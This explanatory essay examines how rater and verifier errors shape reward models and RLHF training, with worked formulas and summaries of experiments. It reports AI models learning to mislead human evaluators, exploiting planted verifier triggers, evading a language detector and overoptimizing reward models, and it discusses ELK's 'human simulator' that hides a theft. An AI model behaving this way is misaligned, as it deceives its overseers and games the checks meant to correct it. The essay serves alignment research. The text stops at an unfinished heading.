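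Written critiques can also mislead raters by reaching the right verdict for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* therefore tests separately whether a model recognizes that a solution is faulty and whether it identifies the actual error. Some of its programming examples include a critique that correctly calls a solution wrong but blames the wrong part. A rater who accepted this critique would label that solution correctly but might mislabel a later one in which the supposed error is harmless.

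### When training makes reviewers' job harder

All these experiments tested people on a fixed set of answers, but in RLHF the model changes in response to what people approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After RLHF, the models were more persuasive but no more accurate, and evaluators approved more wrong answers. People with more time might have caught some of them.

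In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) make a broader argument about using AI models to do alignment research. They focus on tasks "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed", such as deciding whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a more powerful one. If people reward research that looks correct to them, training removes the errors they notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

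Suppose, for example, that a model makes 90 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 10 subtle errors, of which they catch 30%. On average, they miss 11.5 of the 100 errors, or about 12%. If training then cuts the obvious errors to 9 but leaves the 10 subtle ones, equally skilled reviewers will miss about 7.5 of the 19 remaining errors, or 39%.

The number of missed errors has fallen in this example, so concentration alone doesn't make a model worse. But a developer who measured the reviewers before training would be far too confident in them afterward. The model would do worse overall if training also made subtle errors more common because people reward them.

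Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones. An AI doing research might give a test file a name that reveals the test to the model being tested, a mistake so unlike a human's that no reviewer would look for it. If ten AI-written papers all rest on the same false assumption, a reviewer who treats them as independent evidence will become much too confident. Reviewers may also have to hurry because AI models produce so much work, and some arguments may be too hard for any human to follow.

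Bowkis and colleagues discuss careful labeling only briefly. They list several possible improvements, including better selection and training of judges, better interfaces, and structured deliberation among experts. They conclude that these probably won't be enough, because human judgment has limits that more care can't remove. This conclusion is based on argument, not experiment, and they acknowledge that many of current models' errors are still fairly easy to catch.

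It also applies much less to work that people can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI researchers on ten known failures that already had benchmarks or automated audits, and found that they can mitigate such failures. But it warns, citing Bowkis and colleagues' paper, that the result may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

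Bowkis and colleagues propose testing how serious the problem is with two teams. One team would use an AI model to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and the other would try to find them with AI assistance. Because the organizers would know every planted error, they could count what each review method missed instead of relying on how often the reviewers agreed.

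## What a reward model learns from mistaken labels

Some labels will still be wrong after voting and expert review, and the reward model trains on them too. The Bradley-Terry formula shows how random and systematic errors each change the scores the model learns.

### Random errors shrink a lead

Suppose that raters who never slipped would prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that random slips reverse a share e of all labels. A then wins either when raters prefer it and don't slip, or when they prefer B and do:

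(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

Label errors multiply the distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. That factor is positive when e is below one half, so whichever response was ahead stays ahead.

For example, suppose an accurate answer leads its rival by 0.5 points of reward, meaning 62% of raters prefer it. With 10% random errors, it is preferred in 60% of the labels, and the lead that best fits them falls to 0.4 points. With 30% errors, it is preferred in 55% of the labels, and the lead falls to 0.2 points. With 50% errors, the labels are random and the lead is zero.

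A developer who knows e can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on labels without a separate reward model. It replaces the usual training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a label, with

[(1 − e) × (loss on the label as given) − e × (loss on the label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

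On average, this equals the loss from error-free labels. The guide suggests that values of e between 5% and 20% cover most real datasets. At 50%, the formula divides by zero because the labels carry no information about the correct ones.

Random errors still make a lead harder to measure, because they shrink it. If raters err at rate e, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to measure a narrow lead equally precisely. That is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, six times at 30% and a hundred times at 45%.

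### A bias becomes part of the reward

Now suppose that raters never slip but are drawn to some feature, such as a confident tone. Let q be the quality that the designers want to reward. Let f be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the strength of the attraction. Raters then choose according to

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid([q(A) + b × f(A)] − [q(B) + b × f(B)])

This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula with q + b × f in place of q. The reward model that best fits the labels therefore scores responses by q + b × f, so the bias becomes part of the reward.

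If a confident tone adds 0.8 points to the rival answer's score, the accurate answer goes from 0.5 points ahead to 0.3 points behind, and the share of raters who prefer it drops from 62% to 43%.

More labels don't help. With 100 labels on this comparison, luck would still give the accurate answer a majority about 5% of the time. With 1,000, that would happen about once in a million tries. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, study the same problem for labels from a biased AI model. Their formula implies that when a developer relies on such labels alone, the expected squared error of each training step is

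B² + σ²/N

where B is the bias in the training step, σ² measures how much individual labels vary, and N is the number of labels. A larger N shrinks only the second term.

A reward model also can't detect from the labels that the preference for confidence is a mistake, because raters who were right to value a confident tone at 0.8 points would produce the same labels.

A weak bias overturns few comparisons, because it reverses the order only where it exceeds the difference in quality. The 53-to-47 split in the example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk corresponds to a bias of about 0.12 points. The strongest effect that Sharma and colleagues found, a rise from 50% to 56%, corresponds to about 0.24. A bias of that size changes the winner only where unbiased raters would have split more evenly than 56 to 44. But biases can add up. If one response is longer, more confident and more flattering,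 and each trait adds 0.24 points, it starts with an advantage of 0.72 points.

### Networks that learn from mostly wrong labels

Neural networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits. They added 100 random labels for every correct one, and their best network still recognized 91% of digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

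With ten possible digits, about ten of the 100 random labels will be correct by chance. The right digit therefore gets about 11 of every 101 labels, and each wrong digit gets about 10. Because the wrong labels are spread about evenly over the other nine digits, their effects roughly cancel out, leaving a small but consistent push toward the right answer.

The networks needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one. When there were 50, they needed about 10,000 correct labels among roughly half a million in all.

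Theory supports the result. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the chance of a labeling error stays below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. For a choice between two responses, that limit is one half, the same as in the calculation above. The proof covers errors that are equally likely to produce any of the wrong labels.

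Zack Davis's LessWrong dialogue *and all the shoggoths merely players* uses this evidence to question the argument that rater mistakes are dangerous. A pessimist argues that raters' mistakes will teach an AI to game its training. The optimist, Simplicia, replies that networks can learn to recognize digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't likewise cause "a small performance reduction, rather than ... death", but admits that the experiment might not apply to the AI systems that worry the pessimist.

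Simplicia's figure comes from an experiment in which Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong labels more common than others. For instance, a digit might be mislabeled most often as the one it most resembles. This did little harm to accuracy until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one.

A strong bias breaks that condition. In the example of the confident rival, the wrong answer gets 57% of the labels, so a network that learns the most common label will learn the wrong one. Rolnick and colleagues also let label errors depend on which digit an image showed, but not on anything else about the image. They didn't test errors like those of a rater who misreads sevens only when the handwriting is neat.

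Davis's argument is much stronger for weak biases, which leave the better response ahead in most comparisons. The digit experiments still understate the effect on a reward model, because they measure only whether the network's top answer is right, and a smaller lead for the right answer doesn't change that result. A policy is trained on the reward model's scores, so a smaller gap between two responses changes how strongly training favors one over the other.

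### Reversing preference labels

Wu found that participants rarely noticed when a page swapped their choices. To test how reversed labels affect reward models, Wu reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training comparisons and trained 56 reward models on the results. Some were based on DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters, and others on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

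The average gap in score between the preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma, on top of any mistakes already in the data. By the formula for random errors, a narrow lead should halve at 25%, and a lead that wins 90% of the time should halve at about 19%. The formula gives roughly the right scale, but it doesn't explain why Gemma tolerated about twice as many reversals as DeBERTa. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more errors, and Rolnick and colleagues found the same with digits and photographs.

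With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa matched the human choice on new comparisons only 0.9 percentage points less often. The drop was 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing only at 50%. This pattern would fit if random errors shrink the gaps without changing their direction. That would also explain why the share of confident correct verdicts fell from 39% to almost nothing as errors increased, while confident wrong verdicts did not become more common.

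Reversing 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by just 0.9 points but changed its choice in 11% of the test comparisons. Its choice must have gone from matching the human label to contradicting it in about 6% of comparisons, and the other way in about 5%.

A developer who tracks only accuracy could therefore miss a lot of bad labels. Statistical tests can detect even 10% corruption, but they require several reward models or a clean dataset for comparison. Wu mentions a scoring bug in the popular UltraFeedback dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

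Random errors also strengthened the link between a response's length and its score, which the formula doesn't predict. The correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. When half of the labels were reversed, the scores still tended to rank longer responses higher (a rank correlation of 0.39). Those labels contained no information about length or anything else, so the tendency must have come from the model or the training method. Such tendencies seem to affect a reward model's scores more when the labels contain little information about quality.

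### Which labels are wrong

Wu then reversed 30% of the labels in two more targeted ways. For one set of models, the reversed labels were on the clearest comparisons, those with the largest gaps in reward. For another set, they were on the closest calls. Reversing the clear comparisons left most of the signal intact, while reversing the close calls nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa's rankings changed on 23% of test comparisons when the clear labels were reversed and 40% when the close ones were, compared with 20% when 30% of labels were reversed at random.

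This result is surprising because the label on a close call is nearly random when raters are almost evenly split, so reversing it should make little difference, while reversing a clear choice contradicts much stronger evidence. Wu suggests that a reward model learns disproportionately from close calls, but did not test this explanation.

If the result holds up, it weakens the case for careful labeling, because real mistakes also cluster on difficult comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that many standard methods for handling label errors assume that the error rate doesn't depend on the item. Wu's experiment is more extreme than real labeling, though, because it reversed every close call, and real raters would get many of them right.

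### A systematic shift that did no harm

Another experiment seems to point the opposite way. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on HelpSteer2 labels, which rate how much better one response is than another on a seven-level scale from −3 to 3. They corrupted the labels in two ways. Systematic shift noise, as they call it, moves a label one level up or down with equal chance. Random noise replaces it with any of the seven levels. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models on which guessing would score 50%.

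| Share of labels corrupted | Shifted by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Shifting every label did no measurable harm, while replacing them at random did a lot of harm. A quick reader might conclude that systematic errors are safer than random ones.

But the direction of each shift is random and unrelated to the responses, so the reward model has no systematic pattern to learn. The shift also never reverses a preference. A label of 1 ("slightly better") can become 0 or 2, but not −1. Random replacement often does reverse preferences. A label of 3 has a three-in-seven chance of becoming negative when it is replaced, so randomly replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of clear preferences.

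The training method helps too. Afsharrad and colleagues let the reward model learn thresholds, the score gaps at which "slightly better" becomes "better" and so on. If raters as a group use the top of the scale too often, training can adjust the thresholds without changing the scores. This couldn't correct a bias toward confident answers, because the same thresholds apply to every comparison. If raters moved their labels one level toward whichever response sounded more confident, the model would fit those labels better by giving confident responses higher scores.

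These experiments are good evidence that reward models can withstand many unpredictable errors. They largely don't test the harm from predictable errors, because none of them gave raters a preference for a particular feature of the text.

### How rare is rare enough?

Careful labeling would make systematic errors rare, but perhaps not rare enough to keep a reward model from learning them. One way to estimate how rare they must be is to compare two explanations of the same 10,000 labels. The first, a model of quality, predicts the correct label every time and treats mistakes as unpredictable. The second, a model of the rater, also predicts which labels will be wrong.

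Suppose that 100 labels (1%) are wrong and all of the errors are systematic. The best that the model of quality can do is to give each label a 99% chance of being correct. Statisticians measure its fit by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that it gave to what actually happened. The model of the rater predicts every label with certainty and loses nothing, so its advantage is

100 × ln(1/0.01) + 9,900 × ln(1/0.99) ≈ 460 + 100 = 560

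The advantage of 560 nats equals 808 bits. If only ten labels (0.1%) are wrong, it falls to 79 nats, or 114 bits.

The model of the rater is also more complicated because it has to describe the raters' mistakes. By the minimum description length principle, the better explanation is the one that needs fewer bits in total to encode both the model and whatever it fails to predict. The model of the rater is therefore the better explanation only if its extra complexity adds fewer than 808 bits in the first case and 114 in the second.

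Many biases take few bits to describe. If a language model already represents a million features of text, picking out one of them takes about 20 bits. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 labels are wrong and a single feature identifies all ten. A 20-bit rule then replaces the 114 bits needed to record the mistakes as exceptions, so including the bias shortens the description of the labels even though 99.9% of them are correct. If the ten mistakes concern ten unrelated subjects, each needs its own rule, which takes about 20 bits and saves about 11. A model of quality without those rules then gives the shorter description.

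A reward model can learn that a feature goes with rater mistakes without learning to prefer answers that have it. If the feature appears in 1,000 comparisons and raters get only ten of them wrong, predicting the mistakes still saves about 33 bits. But raters pick the correct answer in 99% of those comparisons, so the model learns to lean only slightly toward the feature and still ranks the correct answer higher. The ranking reverses only if most of the labels on some recognizable type of comparison are wrong.

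Random errors make systematic ones harder to spot. The table shows how much a model of the rater helps if random slips also reverse 10% of the labels.

| Comparisons on which raters systematically err | Saving without random errors | Saving with 10% random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 10,000 | 808 bits | 249 bits |
| 10 of 10,000 | 114 bits | 25 bits |

So if majority voting removes the random errors from a dataset, the dataset needs a lower rate of systematic errors to be as safe from this problem as before. But removing the random errors also makes quality easier to learn.

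### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a more general version of this comparison. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter by watching videos and giving their own answers.

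The intended reporter is a "direct translator", which puts what the AI has worked out about the diamond into human terms. Training could instead produce a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

If people label every training video correctly, both reporters fit the labels perfectly. The report says that if people ever make a mistake, training will favor the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake. By the accounting above, a single mistake among 10,000 labels gives the simulator an advantage of about 15 bits. That changes which reporter training favors only if the two are otherwise almost equally complex.

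A human simulator and a direct translator may differ greatly in complexity, and either could be the simpler one. The simulator's complexity depends on how people understand the world, while the translator's also depends on the AI's own internal concepts. As the AI grows, translation could become the more complicated job, and then even perfect labels would favor the simulator. But the simulator has to rework a person's reasoning for every question, while the translator may be able to look up what the AI has already concluded, so rewarding speed might favor the translator. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes possible ways for this to fail and leaves the question open. It looks for methods that would work in the worst case, so it doesn't estimate how likely each outcome is.

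A reward model that has learned to score confident answers higher reproduces one of its raters' mistakes, but it is far from a full simulator of a human rater. A full simulator would also reproduce mistakes that raters would make but didn't make during labeling, such as approving an answer that fools them with a trick they had not yet encountered.

Real neural networks follow this accounting only loosely, because training adjusts parameters in small steps and doesn't search for the shortest description. Networks can memorize isolated errors that no short rule explains. Wu's models ranked responses by length after training on labels that contained no information, even though the shortest description would have been no preference.

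A pretrained language model has already read a great deal about how people misjudge things, so it may need few extra bits to represent raters' mistakes, but it has also learned a lot about accuracy and good reasoning from the same text. In a comment under the dialogue, Davis cites a distinction that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2015 between a system that predicts how a person would label a video and one that recognizes what the video shows. If a video displayed the text "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple", the first system might label it an apple. Christiano expected a search for simple programs to find the first kind of system and a search for small circuits to find the second. Davis thinks the kind that training produces depends on how networks generalize, which is a complicated empirical question.

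## How training a policy can make a rare mistake common

An error rate measured before training describes the responses the policy was writing then. Training makes rewarded responses more common, whether or not they deserved the reward, so a mistake that affects one response in a hundred at the start can affect most responses by the end.

### What a 1% error rate means

Suppose a checker rewards every correct response and 1% of wrong ones. The table shows how it would reward 10,000 responses from policies of different ability.

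| Tasks the policy solves | Correct responses rewarded | Wrong responses rewarded | Share of rewarded responses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 49.7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 100 | 90.9% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row. If the policy solves half its tasks, nearly all the reward goes to good work, but if it solves only 1% of them, about half goes to bad work. Developers often want to train a model on tasks it can't yet do, and on those tasks even a very accurate checker may reward mistakes about as often as successes.

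The effect of these errors depends on whether they are random. If every wrong response has the same 1% chance of being rewarded, wrong responses receive an average reward of 0.01 and correct ones receive 1. Training still favors correct responses, and it doesn't favor any kind of wrong response over another.

Suppose instead that the 1% of wrong responses the checker rewards all contain a certain phrase, and that the checker always rewards this phrase. Those responses earn as much as correct ones. By the formula for the ideal policy, training doesn't change the odds between two responses with equal scores, so both kinds become more common together, at the expense of unrewarded responses. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model is small, a policy that initially solves 1% of its tasks would end up writing about half correct responses and half wrong ones with the phrase. Nearly every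 remaining wrong response would earn a reward, so the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to almost 100% without any change to the checker.

Real training can turn out worse than this because a phrase is usually easier to learn than a skill. The same phrase can earn rewards on every task, while the policy may need to learn something different to solve each one.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

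*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how different verifier errors affect training. The researchers used an automatic verifier instead of human raters so they could plant errors and compare every reward with the right answer. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

The researchers mainly trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. At each of 500 steps, the model wrote four responses to each of 64 questions. The training algorithm compared each response's reward with the average for the four responses to that question, then made above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all four responses earned the reward, the model learned nothing from them.

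The table shows how often each model answered new questions correctly after training with one kind of error.

| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Refuses half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Refuses correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
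| Rewards wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three outcomes. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused a delay, in which the model learned more slowly but ended up nearly as good, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier marked half of its correct answers wrong. Rewarding near misses or "Certainly" caused a plateau, in which the model improved and then stalled well below what it could have reached. Rewarding "python" caused a collapse, which left both models far worse than before training.

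The plateau occurred because the model had almost nothing left to learn from. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was rewarding almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so most groups contained four rewarded responses.

Even extreme false negatives did not cause a collapse. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language-detection software. Both models went on to improve at arithmetic, but each had also picked up an unwanted habit.

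### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

When the models used "Certainly", they more or less just added it to a normal response, and the arithmetic that followed was mostly sound. They could in principle have done the same with "python", but they began writing code that they had no way to run, then made up its output. For the example above, one response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues suspected that the outcome depended on how often the rewarded behavior appeared at the start and whether it went with correct work. They measured the latter with what they call conditional advantage:

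C(t) = average of (true reward − group average) / (group's standard deviation), over responses that contain t

Here t is the trigger, the word or phrase that earns an undeserved reward. A positive C(t) means responses with the trigger are correct more often than responses without it. The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase that the model used in 5% to 15% of its responses before training. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

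| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that went with correct work led to a plateau whether they were common or fairly rare, because training on correct answers made them more common too. Phrases that went with wrong answers had very different effects depending on how common they were. "Let me verify" was rare enough that rewarding correct answers, which mostly lacked it, eliminated it. "Reason step by", which came from the prompt's instructions, was common enough to take over, and the model ended up repeating those instructions endlessly instead of answering.

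The verifier's error rate would not have predicted this. In another experiment, the researchers compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or too low with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but did more harm, especially to OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's arithmetic is imprecise. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, the safest target is 100, which is correct. If it accepts only 100 to 110, the safest target is 105, which is wrong. Verifier errors on only one side of the right answer therefore pull the model away from it, while errors on both sides leave it in the middle of the rewarded range.

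The same error can also affect two models differently. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so rewarding the word made no difference. But rewarding near misses, which had caused only a plateau in the other models, made this one collapse at almost every tolerance the researchers tried. It could already produce nearly correct answers, so those rewards did little to push it toward correct ones.

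### Random errors and errors that a policy can't exploit

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and similarly concluded that the harm an error does depends less on how common it is than on whether the policy can find and repeat whatever triggers it.

For random errors, theory predicts that the learning signal shrinks by a factor of

1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If both rates equal e, this is 1 − 2e, the factor by which random errors shrink differences in the labels that train a reward model. Learning should slow as the factor approaches zero and reverse if it becomes negative. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72% when the rewards were reversed on 40% of training questions. It reached 76% with correct rewards.

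The formula has exceptions. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning. In a different experiment, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered performance by 3 to 5 percentage points, whereas reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2. False positives also did more harm than false negatives even when the factor was the same.

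Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, link a model's tolerance of wrong labels to what it learned before reinforcement learning. Llama trained on mathematics and Qwen trained on graph puzzles, which are rare in Qwen's earlier training data, did worse on new problems once half the labels were wrong. Llama's reward during training hardly depended on how many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing the labels.

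The most encouraging results may not apply widely. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics. In one of them, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. A model that improves even with random rewards will seem to tolerate errors in the reward.

Some systematic errors also behave much like random ones because the policy can't exploit them. A wrong answer key for one question doesn't give the policy a trick that works on others. In one study, researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. Replacing 10% of them lowered scores by 1.5 points on average, and replacing all of them lowered scores by 9.8. The loss grew steadily with the error rate, without a collapse.

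When a trick wins a judge's approval, a policy can learn to use it almost everywhere. Some AI judges approve responses just for opening as if they were about to reason. A policy trained against one of these judges output only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time.

### Weak tests that did little harm

Planted errors might be unusually easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) instead studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of short programming tasks. Each task has about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. A later project added about 105 more per task. Zhang trained copies of the same small Qwen model on 250 tasks, some copies with the original tests and others with the larger set, and chose the main analysis before collecting the data.

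The weaker tests gave about 8 percentage points more reward. But on tasks not used in training, models trained on them scored only 0.2 points lower than models trained on the stronger tests, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely given the results. Both groups of models improved during training.

Many of the extra rewards went to real mistakes. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests and classified 48% as wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faults in the larger set. A check before training had marked 77 of the training tasks as leaky. On those tasks, 46% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2% on the remaining tasks.

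Yet rewarded mistakes did not become more common during the 400 training steps. Nor did they in 800-step follow-up runs with two other small models, though a modest rise could have gone undetected in one of those runs. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. When a correct and an incorrect program both pass, they earn the same reward, so training does not favor the incorrect one.

The results probably differ from the arithmetic experiments because a wrong program that passes three weak tests earns a reward on only one task, while "python" earned one on every question. On the largest leaky task, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't settled on a reliable trick there. Larger models or much longer training might still produce one, and Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short runs.

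### What carries over to human raters

The experiments so far in this section used automatic checks in place of people, so their figures don't measure how much a human mistake would reduce accuracy. But the arithmetic of the 1% example requires only that some wrong responses earn a reward, so it applies equally when the reward comes from people or from a model trained on their labels.

The distinction between narrow and widely useful mistakes should also apply to human raters. A rater's false belief about one historical date is like a weak test for one programming task, while a preference for confident answers is like the planted words, because a policy can sound confident about anything. Several of the best-documented human biases, including those toward length, confidence and agreement, are widely useful in this way.

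Whether such a bias stalls training or makes the policy worse may depend on whether the favored trait usually accompanies good work. Longer answers are often better, so rewarding length may act more like rewarding "Certainly". But Hosking and colleagues found that assertive responses contained factual errors about twice as often as cautious ones, so rewarding assertiveness looks more dangerous.

Human raters are less consistent than a planted rule, which offers some protection. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reward the word "python" only half the time, the model no longer exploited it. When the verifier rewarded the word 80% of the time, training slowed a lot but did not fully collapse.

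A reward model can remove the protection that inconsistency among raters provides. If a trick fools 70% of raters, the reward model that best fits their labels scores the wrong response higher every time. Inconsistency therefore protects the policy only from tricks that fool fewer than half of the raters.

Human raters would also notice a model that only repeated its instructions, but they can correct that behavior only if they see it. People who labeled responses before training would never see it.

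Experiments with AI judges come somewhat closer to human rating, because the judges assess open-ended work and have preferences of their own. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers planted eight biases in such judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps. In another study, a weak AI judge graded medical answers against written criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't really meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

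### Pushing a reward model too far

Unlike a simple pass-or-fail verifier, a reward model has no maximum score, so a policy can keep raising its score long after its responses have stopped improving. Researchers call this overoptimization.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens when a policy is optimized against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, always choosing the response it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and scored those policies with the gold model. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

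In one method, best-of-n, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gold score then closely followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.2 for b, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the policy writes about 1,400 responses. With 60,000 responses, it falls to 1.16. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

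Careful labeling would not have prevented this, because the labels already matched the gold model's judgments exactly. The errors came from how the smaller models generalized, and they weren't simple noise. If a score were quality plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves, choosing higher scores would always raise expected quality. If quality and noise varied equally, expected quality would rise by half as much as the score. Such noise would make progress look larger than it was, but it wouldn't make expected quality fall.

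Reward models of every size were barely better than guessing with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but improved with more data after that. Penalizing the policy for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train the policy directly on labels also overoptimize, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

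Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of data matters. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the most a policy can gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The rule fitted well in tests with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger gold model. It still held when random noise changed about a third of the labels, mostly on close calls.

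If the gain is proportional to that square root, ten million labels allow only about 32% more improvement than 10,000. A developer may therefore not lose much by collecting far fewer labels, which supports one part of the case for careful labeling. But the researchers changed labels at random and selected among responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the experiment doesn't show that 10,000 labels with a systematic error are safe to optimize against.

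### A small average error can hide a large one

Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a low average error in a reward model does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose, for example, that ordinary responses deserve 1 point and the reward model gives them exactly 1. One response in a million is of a strange kind that deserves 0 but gets 2. The average error is only 0.000002 points, and a sample of 10,000 responses has about a 1% chance of including any of the strange ones. But a policy that maximizes the score will write only strange responses, because they score highest.

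A penalty for drifting from the starting model can keep strange responses rare if it is strong enough. The formula for the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of a strange response by e^(1/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. About 2% of the policy's responses are strange when β is 0.1, and 99.8% are when β is 0.05. A fairly small change in this setting therefore determines whether an error that testers would almost certainly miss stays uncommon or appears in nearly every response.

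*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces such failures to the gap between the responses people labeled and those the policy later writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, training may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels of the original responses. The reward model that best fits those responses can fit the new ones poorly.

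Other theoretical results are more hopeful. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that if the labeled responses cover the relevant features well enough, the policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. Quadrupling the labels would then halve the shortfall. But this guarantee is about error from limited data, and the paper warns that training will pass on biases in the labels.

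Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why very rare errors often do little harm in practice. In a simplified model of training, they prove that wrong rewards for a sufficiently improbable set of responses hardly affect the policy over a given period. The maximum probability for which this holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training. They also show that some errors help. If a reward model scores a mediocre response too low, the policy is less likely to get stuck producing it and may reach a better one sooner.

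### Singling out the users who are easiest to influence

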